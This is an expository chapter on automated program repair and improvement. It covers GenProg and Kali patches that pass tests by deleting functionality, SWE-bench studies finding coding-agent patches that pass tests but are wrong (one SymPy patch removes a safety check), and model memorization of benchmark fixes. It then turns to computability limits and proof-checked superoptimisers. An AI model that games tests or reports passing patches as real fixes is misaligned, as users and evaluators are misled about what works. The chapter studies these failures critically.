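GenProg builds repairs only from code already in the program. This approach assumes that if a programmer forgot a check in one place, the same program probably has a correct version of it elsewhere. Restricting repairs to existing code keeps the search manageable, but GenProg cannot make a repair that needs an expression found nowhere in the program.

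In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs at a cost of $8 each. GenProg accepted each patch because the patched program passed the tests.

### What the accepted patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the published patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair tries random patches without GenProg's evolutionary search, and AE searches without random choices.

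They first checked whether the patched programs gave the right outputs on the tests that the tools had used. For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, no published patch did. Some of the tests checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, and treated 0 as success. A program could therefore pass by printing nothing and stopping normally.

Qi and colleagues then checked whether the remaining patches had removed the fault. For each incorrect patch, they supplied a test that showed the fault was still there.

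| Tool | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 removed functionality, with the same effect as a single deletion or an added instruction to return or exit early. Suppose a program crashes while drawing the shadow in a picture, and the only test with a shadow checks the picture's width. Deleting the shadow code stops the crash, so the test passes. Some of the real patches removed features that users would want, and some introduced security vulnerabilities by deleting checks.

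Qi and colleagues built the fourth tool, Kali, to test how well a repair tool could do with deletion alone. Kali can delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. It found plausible patches for more bugs than GenProg did, and correct patches for at least as many. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but its patches often pointed to the lines a programmer needed to change.

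The obvious remedy was a better test suite, so they corrected the tests, added ones that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. The new tests ruled out the incorrect patches but didn't help GenProg find correct ones, so it produced no patches.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GenProg could not express the repairs. The possible edits of a later tool, SPR, included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could express only three of those patches. The second is that fitness scores barely guided the search. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed every other test. A partial repair would score no higher than no patch at all, which made evolution little better than random search.

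In 36 of the benchmark's 105 cases, the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to fix. Still, other tools did better on the same benchmark. Prophet, which learns from a large collection of human repairs what successful patches look like, produced correct patches for 14 cases. Qi and colleagues conclude that a repair tool needs information beyond whether its patch passes the tests.

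Smith and colleagues measured the same problem on a larger number of much smaller programs. They collected 998 faulty versions of six exercises from a first-year programming course, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each exercise had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a test-generation tool called KLEE produced most of the other, aiming to cover every branch of a correct solution. A repair tool could use one suite to build its patch, and the researchers could test the patch on the other.

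They ran GenProg on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, and it found a patch for 466 of them. Each patch passed all the tests GenProg had used, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. RSRepair, then called TrpAutoRepair, had the same median. When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, both tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

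This is overfitting, in which a patch passes the tests the tool used but fails others. More complete test suites reduced it, but the source of the tests also mattered. Patches that GenProg built from KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built from the instructor's tests did on KLEE's, even though KLEE's tests covered every branch of the correct solution.

The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than they did. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests a submission passed, but not the tests themselves. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages may not carry over to large software. But Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in repairs to large programs, and Le and colleagues found that repair by synthesis also overfits. A synthesiser that gets its conditions from a test suite can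 satisfy all those conditions and still produce an incorrect program.

### Language-model patches

A language model can write code that appears nowhere in the program, so it is not limited to the edits GenProg can make. Researchers usually compare repairers based on language models on SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark with 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a problem that the project's developers have already solved. The coding agent gets the original report, called an issue, and the code from before the fix. It returns a patch without seeing the tests that check it.

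In SWE-bench, a patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both before and after, which check whether the patch broke existing behavior. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three coding agents. The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers changed while fixing each issue. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of a project's test files, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed.

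PatchDiff is a tool that looks for faults no existing test would reveal. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' fix and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. It runs each test twenty times on both versions to exclude tests with erratic results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

One of these patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation switched off, it also rejected the ordinary point (1, 2). The developers corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. SymPy then accepted (1, 2) and the tests passed, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The patch got rid of an error message by removing a safeguard, much as GenProg's patches did.

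A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct, since the two may differ only on inputs that don't matter. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 fixed the reported problem but broke something else. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, and the agents' reported scores are about six percentage points too high.

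The 51 undecided patches suggest that little of the specification is written down. The researchers had the issue, the code, the developers' fix and the tests, but in two thirds of the cases they still could not tell what the program should do. The true error rate could therefore be well above 11%.

Other studies also found wrong patches among those that passed, but the percentages depend on the agents and on how the patches were checked. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches from an earlier agent that used GPT-4, which found that 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to patches from the top thirty agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or nearly 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped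 to fifth place.

To make the new tests, Yu and colleagues first looked for relevant code that the old tests did not exercise. They then generated patches that looked right but were wrong, and used them to find gaps in the tests. This is similar to counterexample-guided synthesis with the roles reversed, since a wrong program leads to a better test.

An agent can also write its own tests and revise its patch until the patch passes. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports an experiment with 220 patches that had failed tests written by a language model. After the model revised the patches with the tests in view, 22 passed, but 14 of those 22 failed the benchmark's hidden tests, so the model-written tests were a poor substitute for the hidden ones. The model was less successful at passing the model-written tests when it was told only whether it had passed and was not shown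 the tests.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Stricter tests catch more wrong patches, but they can also reject correct ones. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to details of the developers' fix. They revised or removed those tests, which would otherwise have rejected some patches only because they solved the problem differently.

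Judging a test suite therefore requires testing both whether it accepts incorrect patches and whether it rejects correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this by collecting several correct and several incorrect patches for each issue. Checking a suite against only the developers' fix can't reveal whether it would reject other correct solutions.

The original SWE-bench tests have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the Verified set. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the tasks:

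- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

One task with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The developers' solution happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, so an agent can produce correct diagrams and still fail before the tests check any of them.

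One task with wide tests comes from SymPy, whose developers fixed three separate issues in one change. The benchmark took its tests from that change, but the task description contains only one of the issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4% covers only 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tasks are likely to be among those that a model keeps failing. About 82 of the 138 were flawed, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Leading scores were already around 80%, so the flawed tasks were a large part of what remained to be solved.

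Models nevertheless solved some tasks that looked almost impossible, including 31 that OpenAI counted for GPT-5.2. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the developers' fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks, so they had probably been trained on those tasks. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can pass even a test that rejects every other solution, so its score partly measures memorization.

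OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups reviewed separately. Human-supervised investigator agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

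*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a lower figure than OpenAI's. One person audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The post counts tasks that a good programmer could not pass, whereas OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests are so incomplete that an unfinished solution can pass. The engineers chose incomplete tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

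Many of these flaws arise because the developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, usually after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. A test written for that purpose can safely rely on the name of a function that everyone on the project can see. But when the same test is used to decide whether to accept an agent's patch, the developers' program becomes the specification, including choices they could just as well have made differently.

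## What no improver can do

Some tasks are impossible for any improver, even with a complete specification and unlimited computing time. The proofs assume that inputs can be any size and that programs never run out of memory. Most show that no single program can succeed in every case, so they leave open how well an improver can do on the programs people actually write.

### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

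The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always do this. If a program H could, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program finishes on its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H's answer says it will do, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

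A program that could always tell whether P′ is strictly more correct than P would solve the halting problem. Take any program M and any input *w*, and suppose the specification requires the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*. Let P run forever on every input. Let P′ first run M on *w*, ignore the result, and then return the correct sum. P′ is right on every input if M finishes on *w*, and otherwise it never returns anything, just like P. So P′ is strictly more correct than P exactly when M finishes on *w*.

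The difficulty remains even if we compare only programs that always finish. On input *n*, let P idle for 1,000,000(*n* + 1) steps and then return 0. Let P′ first run M on *w* for *n* steps, which takes far less time. If M is still running, P′ returns 0 at once. If M has finished, P′ idles for twice as long as P does and then returns 0. Both programs return 0 on every input, and P′ is faster on every input exactly when M never finishes on *w*.

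The proof applies to claims about all inputs. An improver can always compare two programs on a fixed list of inputs, with a time limit for each, by running both. Most utilities, including the puzzle score from STOP, test programs this way.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle the halting problem is solvable for them. If a machine returns to an earlier state without receiving new input, it will repeat itself forever. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so waiting for a repetition is impractical.

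### Rice's theorem

In the 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result. A property of programs is behavioural if, whenever two programs are equivalent, either both have it or both lack it. (Equivalent programs must also run forever on the same inputs.) Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

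The proof uses the same trick. Suppose first that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any M and *w*, we can write a program that first runs M on *w* and then does whatever Q does. If M finishes, the new program is equivalent to Q and has the property. Otherwise, it runs forever on every input and lacks the property. A program that could detect the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

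Meeting a given specification is a behavioural property, and so is being at least as correct as a particular old program P. If P is right on at least one input, as almost every program worth repairing is, then P has the second property and a program that runs forever lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no program can then decide for every possible replacement whether that replacement keeps all of P's correct answers.

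Many useful properties of programs are not behavioural, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them. For example, a computer can measure a program's length by counting characters, and it can find out whether the program finishes within 1,000 steps on the input 5 by running it for that long. The theorem also concerns the set of all programs, and deciding a behavioural property can be easy within a smaller set. The checker in the synthesis example could decide such a property because every candidate finished and the number of inputs was limited.

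### Full employment for compiler writers

A compiler that always produced the shortest equivalent program could solve the halting problem. If a program that takes no input and prints nothing runs forever, it is equivalent to a single instruction that jumps back to itself, so the compiler would have to reduce it to something that short. Anyone could then find out whether such a program finishes by compiling it and looking at the result.

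Ward (2001), in a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers, proves that every optimising compiler has a better one. Suppose that the compiler C never changes what a program does, and let ABORT be the shortest program that never finishes. There must be some program P that never finishes but C does not reduce to ABORT, because otherwise C would solve the halting problem. A new compiler that returns ABORT for P and does the same as C for everything else is better than C on one program and equally good on the rest.

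Compiler writers call this the full-employment theorem, since it means there is always a better compiler left to write. Despite the joking name, it is "actually a theorem", as Steffen tells students in his compiler course notes.

We can even construct P from C. Let P be a program that runs C on P's own text and stops only if the result is ABORT. If C returned ABORT, P would stop, so C would have changed what P does. C must therefore return something else, and P runs forever. An improver for compilers can take any correct compiler, construct P, add a special case that compiles P to ABORT, and repeat the process on the new compiler. This produces an endless series of strictly better compilers, but the improvements are worth almost nothing because they only help programs written to defeat the previous compiler. The theorem doesn't limit how good a compiler can be on ordinary software.

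### Rogers's fixed-point theorem

According to a theorem named after the logician Hartley Rogers, every transformation, in van Emde Boas's sense, leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. If φₙ stands for the function that program *n* computes, then for every transformation σ there is a program *n* with

*φ_σ(n) = φₙ*

The proof constructs *n* in three steps.

1. For any program *d*, let *g*(*d*) be the following program. Given an input *x*, it runs *d* on the number *d*. If the result is a number, it runs the program with that number on *x*.
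2. A computer can write out *g*(*d*) without running *d*, so *g* is a transformation. Let *e* be a program that takes *d* and returns σ(*g*(*d*)).
3. Let *n* be *g*(*e*). Given *x*, program *n* runs *e* on *e*, which returns σ(*g*(*e*)). Since *g*(*e*) is *n*, this is σ(*n*). Program *n* then runs σ(*n*) on *x*.

So *n* gives whatever output σ(*n*) gives, and runs forever whenever σ(*n*) does.

The theorem does not rule out a perfect repairer for a specification that some program meets. A trivial example is the constant improver, which ignores its input and always returns the same correct program *c*, such as one known to add numbers correctly. It replaces every incorrect program with a correct one, so it improves them all by the standard of relative correctness. It leaves behaviour unchanged only for programs already equivalent to *c*, which have no faults to repair. Another trivial improver,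 the identity, returns every program as it is, so it leaves the behaviour of all programs unchanged.

Rogers's theorem rules out an improver for a specification that no program meets. The halting problem is such a specification, since every program that tries to answer it gets at least one question wrong. Each of these programs has a strictly more correct replacement, which handles one of the wrong answers as a special case. But no computable transformation can find such a replacement for every program, because each transformation leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

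The obvious way to improve a program H that is supposed to solve the halting problem doesn't work if H runs forever on the question being fixed. H fails on the question of whether D, constructed from H as before, finishes on its own text. So the improver adds a special case for that question, in which the new program runs H and reverses its answer. If H gives an answer, that answer is wrong, and the new program is right. But if H runs forever, so does the new program, because it is waiting for an answer to reverse. D runs forever in this case too, so the correct answer is that D never finishes. The improver can't simply insert this answer, because it has no general way to tell that H will run forever.

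Rogers's theorem also concerns only a program's behaviour, not its efficiency. In the proof, *n* does some extra work and then runs σ(*n*), so σ(*n*) may well be faster.

### Getting faster without end

Running time and memory use are whole numbers, so they can't fall forever. If a program takes 1,000 steps on the input 5, a series of replacements can lower its time on that input at most 1,000 times. An improver therefore can't keep lowering running time or memory use on every input each time it runs.

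The result changes if each replacement is allowed finitely many exceptions. The table shows how many steps each program takes in a hypothetical series of programs for the same function. Program *k* takes *h*(*n* − *k*) steps on input *n*, where *h*(*m*) is 1 for *m* up to 1, and each later value is one more than 2 to the power of the previous value.

| Program | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 5 |
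|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 513 | a 155-digit number |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 513 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In every column the cost falls to 1 and stays there. But the series never ends, because on all but a few small inputs, each program's cost is at most the base-2 logarithm of the previous program's cost.

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that there are functions whose programs form a series like this, and that the gaps between programs can be as large as anyone likes. Let Φᵢ(*x*) be the cost of running program *i* on the input *x*. His speedup theorem states:

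*For every computable function r that is defined on all inputs, there is a computable function f, also defined on all inputs, such that for every program i that computes f, there is a program j that also computes f, with r(Φⱼ(x)) ≤ Φᵢ(x) for all but finitely many x.*

For example, if *r*(*m*) = 2^*m*, then for every program for *f* there is another whose running time is at most the logarithm of the first one's. The same is true of that second program, and so on.

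The theorem holds for any measure of a program's resource use that meets two conditions. The measure must be defined for a program and an input exactly when the program finishes on that input, and a computer must be able to check whether its value equals a given number. Time and memory both qualify, provided that they count as undefined for a run that never finishes. A measure that assigned 0 to every run that finishes would not qualify, because checking whether its value is 0 would solve the halting problem.

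Blum's proof relied on programs that refer to their own code. In 1971 Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, found a more direct one. They measured memory, since a program can use the same memory for one calculation after another. The function *f* is easiest to describe in the way that van Emde Boas constructs it:

1. Number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. On every input *n* greater than *i*, give program *i* a memory limit of *h*(*n* − *i*). Choose *h* so that each value is greater than *r* of the previous one, as in the table.
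2. Cancel program *i* at the first input greater than *i* on which it finishes within its limit.
3. Let *f*(*n*) be 1 more than the largest answer that any program cancelled at *n* gives there. If there are none, let *f*(*n*) be 1.

If program *i* computes *f*, it can never stay within its memory limit. If it did, it would be cancelled at some *n*, and *f*(*n*) would be larger than the program's answer, which contradicts the assumption that it computes *f*. So program *i* needs more than *h*(*n* − *i*) memory on every *n* greater than *i*.

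Most of the memory needed to compute *f* is used to run the programs with low numbers, because they have the highest limits. But each program affects *f* on at most one input, so for any *k*, programs 0 to *k* have no effect on *f* beyond a certain input. A more efficient program for *f* can store the values up to that input in a table, and on later inputs run only the programs numbered above *k*. This takes at most *h*(*n* − *k*) memory, if *h* grows fast enough to cover the bookkeeping.

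For any program *i* for *f*, let *k* be *i* + 1. The program with the table needs at most *h*(*n* − *i* − 1) memory on large inputs. Program *i* needs more than *h*(*n* − *i*), which is greater than *r*(*h*(*n* − *i* − 1)), so the program with the table has the required speedup. Hartmanis and Hopcroft extend the result from memory to time and other resources by using the fact that any two measures of resource use limit each other by some computable function.

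Such a function has no fastest program, so no improver can return one. Meyer and Fischer (1972) point out in *Computational speed-up by effective operators* that it therefore makes no sense to define the difficulty of these functions as the running time of their fastest program. Hartmanis and Hopcroft compare a computer that performs an astronomical number of operations per second with one that performs a single operation every hundred years. For some functions, whatever program the fast computer runs, the slow one can run another that finishes sooner on all sufficiently large inputs.

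Many other functions do have nearly optimal programs. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that for every complexity measure there is a fixed factor, itself a computable function, such that functions of arbitrarily high complexity have programs that nobody can speed up by that factor. For example, van Emde Boas notes that a program that sorts *n* numbers in time proportional to *n* log *n* counts as optimal if we ignore a sufficiently large overhead.

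### Finding the faster program

The speedup theorem guarantees that a faster program exists, but not that a computer can find it. In *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (1971), Blum proved that no general method can find it. Van Emde Boas states the result roughly as follows. Let *r* be a sufficiently large speedup, and let *f* be any computable function defined on all inputs. Then no single program can turn every program for *f* into another program for *f* that is faster by *r* on all but finitely many inputs.

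If *f* has a nearly optimal program, this is obvious, since at some point the improver has nothing faster to return. The theorem is more surprising for functions with endless speedup, where every program has a faster replacement.

Van Emde Boas remarks that people reading a proof of the speedup theorem for the first time often think it provides a method for finding the faster program. They overlook the table, whose necessary length depends on when the last cancellation among programs 0 to *k* occurs. Some of these programs will never be cancelled, and no general method can identify them. A program that has exceeded its limit on the first billion inputs may meet it on the next one, or never. The necessary length is a definite number, but no improver, or any other program, can compute it for every *k*.

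Asperti ran into the same problem in 2015 when using a computer to check a proof of the theorem for *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*. The proof assistant, Matita, uses a logic in which proving that a number exists normally means showing how to find it. The usual proof relies on finding the first input on which a program meets its limit, but this search can go on forever, and no upper bound is available in advance. Asperti had to prove a weaker statement, that two versions of the function can't keep differing forever, without identifying where the last difference occurs.

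An improver could try to store less information, since it is enough to know how many of the programs from 0 to *k* will ever be cancelled. The new program runs the slow checks until it has counted that many cancellations, and then omits them. The number is between 0 and *k* + 1, so one of only *k* + 2 candidates is right, but the improver can't tell which. If it picks a number that is too low, the new program stops checking too early and gives up to *k* + 1 wrong answers. If the number is too high, the new program never stops making the slow checks.

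Blum had proved a related result in 1967, that no computer can list programs for *f* so that every program for *f* has a much faster one on the list. If a computer could produce such a list, we could write a program for *f* that runs all the listed programs side by side, starting a few at a time, and returns the first answer. For large inputs, this program would be nearly as efficient as any program on the list, so none of them could be much faster.

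In that paper, Blum claimed that this result also ruled out a method for finding faster programs, but in 1971 he acknowledged that it didn't. With such a method, we could start from one program for *f*, apply the method repeatedly, and list the results. The program that runs all of them side by side would be about as fast as any of them, but the method could still turn this combined program into a faster one that is not on the list. Ruling out the method required a separate proof.

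Weaker kinds of speedup can be automated. Hartmanis and Hopcroft mention that a computer can cut a Turing machine's memory use by a constant factor. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer whose memory is a tape of cells, and it needs fewer cells if each one can hold more symbols. Blum also showed that a computer can find large speedups if the new program may give finitely many wrong answers. The new program searches for a faster program as it runs, and by the time it finds one, it has made only finitely many mistakes. This is not an improvement for a user who cares about every output, or by the standard of relative correctness if the old program was right on the inputs the new one gets wrong.

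Finding the best program can be impossible even when one exists. In the 1970s Donald Alton proved that no computable optimiser works for all functions that have nearly optimal programs. Zeugmann (1988) strengthened the result with a set of very simple functions. Each is 0 on all but finitely many inputs, and its value at 0 is the number of a program that computes it. Two programs for functions in this set are equivalent exactly when they return the same number at 0, so checking equivalence is easy. Yet no optimiser can turn every program for these functions into a nearly optimal one, even by a generous definition of "nearly". So optimisation can be impossible for reasons other than the difficulty of telling whether programs are equivalent. Zeugmann also found sets of functions for which such an optimiser does exist, including some that contain functions that are arbitrarily hard to compute.

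### Artificial functions and enormous inputs

Blum's functions have no use outside the proof. *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (2009) calls them unnatural, because Blum constructed them solely to have this property. A programmer who wants to speed up a browser or a database has no reason to think the theorem applies to that program.

Another objection is that the gains may appear only on inputs too large to matter. Van Emde Boas considers a replacement that becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10^1000. Nobody will ever run such a program on an input where it helps. The theorem also guarantees no gain on 32-bit integers, since there are only finitely many. Hartmanis and Hopcroft concede that a practical programmer usually cares about a specific input or a limited range.

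A full table removes much of this delay, because the new program can look up the early answers. But the table may be far too large to store. Keeping only the number of cancellations makes the program small, but it stays slow up to some unknown point. Van Emde Boas cites a theorem by Claus-Peter Schnorr showing that this trade-off is unavoidable. If the speedup is large enough, no computable function of the old program can bound both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it is not faster.

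Schnorr's theorem makes Blum's speedups look even less useful in practice. Someone who knows that a faster program exists may have no way to tell whether it would fit on any computer or when it would start saving time. The speedup theorems are therefore very weak evidence about how far compilers or coding agents can improve ordinary programs. But they do refute the general claim that every computable function has a best program, which an ideal improver would find.

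Some natural problems, such as matrix multiplication, have weaker forms of speedup. Methods in the style of Volker Strassen multiply small matrices using fewer multiplications than the usual rule, and apply the same scheme to the blocks of larger matrices. *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* cites a 1982 result that for every scheme of this kind there is a better one. Some researchers suspect that matrix multiplication and the multiplication of whole numbers have slight speedups in general, partly because there are so many algorithms for them, but nobody has proved it.

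Van Emde Boas gives the example of recognising regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of texts, that leave at least one text unmatched. A pattern may include an instruction to repeat part of itself twice. For every program that does this task, another program needs only about logarithmic memory on infinitely many patterns for which the original needs exponential memory. Running the two side by side gives a program that is never much worse than the original and sometimes far better.

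This kind of gain is easier to understand than Blum's. The original program can do badly on simple patterns that it doesn't recognise as simple, so the new program handles them as a special case. Programmers do the same when a general method takes hours on an input whose answer is obvious. But the result is still about infinitely many inputs, which may not include the ones users have.

### Improvers that may return "no change found"

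Most of these limits depend on requiring an improver to succeed every time. Without that requirement, an improver can search for a change that it can show to be safe and useful. If it finds none in the time allowed, it returns the old program with the message "no change found".

Such an improver doesn't need to solve the halting problem, because it doesn't have to determine whether every possible change is safe. A compiler that reuses a value it has just computed, as the FORTRAN translator did, needs only a rule that covers this case. If the compiler can't determine whether a more complicated change is safe, it rejects the change. This lets it avoid bad changes, though it may also reject many good ones.

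Rogers's theorem doesn't rule out such an improver either, because it requires only that at least one program keep the same behaviour, and the improver leaves many programs unchanged. When a program can't get any faster on some input, the improver can stop. For one of Blum's functions, it may find several faster versions and then fail to find the next, even though one exists. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2001) avoids the speedup theorem differently, by considering only programs with a proof of correctness.

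The message "no change found" can mean that no better program exists, that the search ended too soon, or that the improver could not establish that a good change was good. No improver can always tell these cases apart. If it could determine for every program whether a strictly more correct one existed, it could also determine whether the program was already correct, at least for a specification that some program meets. Rice's theorem rules that out.

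The identity function would satisfy the weaker requirement by reporting "no change found" for every program. An improver's value therefore depends on how many good changes it finds and recognises, and the impossibility theorems don't estimate that number for ordinary software.

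## Accepting only changes that are proved

An improver that may return "no change found" can reject every change that comes without a proof. Compiler developers already work this way with short pieces of code. In theory, a program could follow the same rule while rewriting all of its own code, but the search for proofs would take far too long, and Löb's theorem limits what such a program can prove about its successors.

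### Searching for the best instruction sequence

A superoptimiser searches through sequences of machine instructions for the shortest or fastest one that does the same job as the original code, whereas most compilers apply a fixed list of changes. Massalin introduced the idea in 1987 with a program that tried longer and longer sequences. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) reports that the program picked the first sequence that matched the original code on a set of test cases.

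One of Massalin's examples computes the sign (1, 0 or −1) of a 32-bit number *x*. Most programmers would use comparisons and jumps, but the superoptimiser's version has four instructions and no jumps. It uses a carry bit and two registers (small stores inside the processor), A and B. A holds *x* at the start, and B holds the answer at the end. The processor sets the carry bit to 1 if an addition overflows or a subtraction borrows, and to 0 otherwise.

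1. Add A to itself.
2. Subtract B and the carry bit from B.
3. Subtract A and the carry bit from 0, and put the result in A.
4. Add B and the carry bit to B.

| After step | *x* = 5 | *x* = 0 | *x* = −5 | *x* = −2,147,483,648 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 10, carry 0 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 1 |
| 2 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 | B = −1, carry 1 |
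| 3 | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = 9, carry 1 | A = −1, carry 1 |
| 4 | B = 1 | B = 0 | B = −1 | B = −1 |

The processor stores −5 as 2^32 − 5, so doubling it overflows. After step 1, the carry bit is 1 exactly when *x* is negative, and step 2 produces −1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Step 3 borrows unless A and the carry bit are both 0, which happens only when *x* = 0. Step 4 then computes 0 + 1 for positive *x*, 0 + 0 for zero and −2 + 1 for negative *x*.

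Suppose the search produces a slightly different sequence, in which step 3 subtracts only A from 0 and ignores the carry bit. This version is right for every input except −2,147,483,648. For that input, A is 0 after step 1, so step 3 doesn't borrow, and step 4 returns −2. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of including that input. A careful tester would probably try the most negative number anyway, but other wrong sequences fail on less obvious inputs.

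An equivalence checker can find the mistake without relying on luck. It translates both programs into logical formulas about the bits of *x* and the registers, then uses a solver to search for a value of *x* for which the results differ. For the faulty sequence, the solver can return −2,147,483,648. No such value exists for the correct sequence, and once the solver has established this, the programs are proved equivalent. The halting problem doesn't prevent this check, because code without loops always finishes and a 32-bit number has finitely many values, but the solver may still run out of time.

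### Tests first, then a proof

Massalin's method could reach sequences of 12 instructions, but only by choosing from a set of 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. With 15 kinds, there are about 1.3 × 10^14 sequences of that length, even ignoring the choice of registers. The processors that Schkufza and colleagues worked with have nearly 400 kinds, which gives about 4 × 10^28 sequences of 11 instructions.

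Their superoptimiser, STOKE, searches at random instead. It makes a random change to the current sequence and calculates a score, the sum of a penalty for wrong outputs and an estimate of the running time. It always accepts a change that lowers the score. If the score rises by Δ, STOKE accepts the change with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a constant. With β = 1, it accepts a rise of 2 about 14% of the time. Accepting some bad changes lets the search leave a sequence that no single change improves.

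The validator was too slow to run after every change, managing fewer than 100 checks per second on STOKE's benchmarks. STOKE therefore guides its proposals by running each candidate on test inputs and counting how many output bits differ from the original's. This also gives partial credit to candidates that are nearly right, which a yes-or-no proof can't do. STOKE sends only the most promising candidates to the validator and accepts only those it proves correct.

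In one example, Schkufza and colleagues gave STOKE unoptimised code for Montgomery multiplication, a routine in the OpenSSL cryptography library. GCC's fully optimised version does four multiplications and combines the results. STOKE found a version that uses a single, larger multiplication instruction. This version was 16 lines shorter than GCC's, 1.6 times faster, and slightly faster than code an expert had written by hand. The researchers believed no faster version was possible on that processor, but the validator had proved only that the code was equivalent to the original.

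They also note that no series of short replacements leads from GCC's version to STOKE's. An earlier superoptimiser by Bansal replaced sequences of at most six instructions with shorter ones from a precomputed database, so it could not have made this improvement however often it ran. STOKE can handle longer sequences, but only if they contain no loops.

Later superoptimisers work on other kinds of code. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) mentions SuperStack, for programs on stack-based virtual machines, and Souper, for a part of LLVM's intermediate language. LLVM is the compiler software that Clang and Rust share, and it does much of its optimisation in this language.

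### Checking each output of an optimiser

Proving that an optimiser never makes a mistake is a large job, and developers would have to revise the proof whenever they changed the optimiser. Translation validation instead checks the result of each transformation. A validator compares the old code with the new and either proves that the new code is acceptable or reports an input on which it isn't. Bugs in the optimiser then do no harm, as long as the validator catches the bad results.

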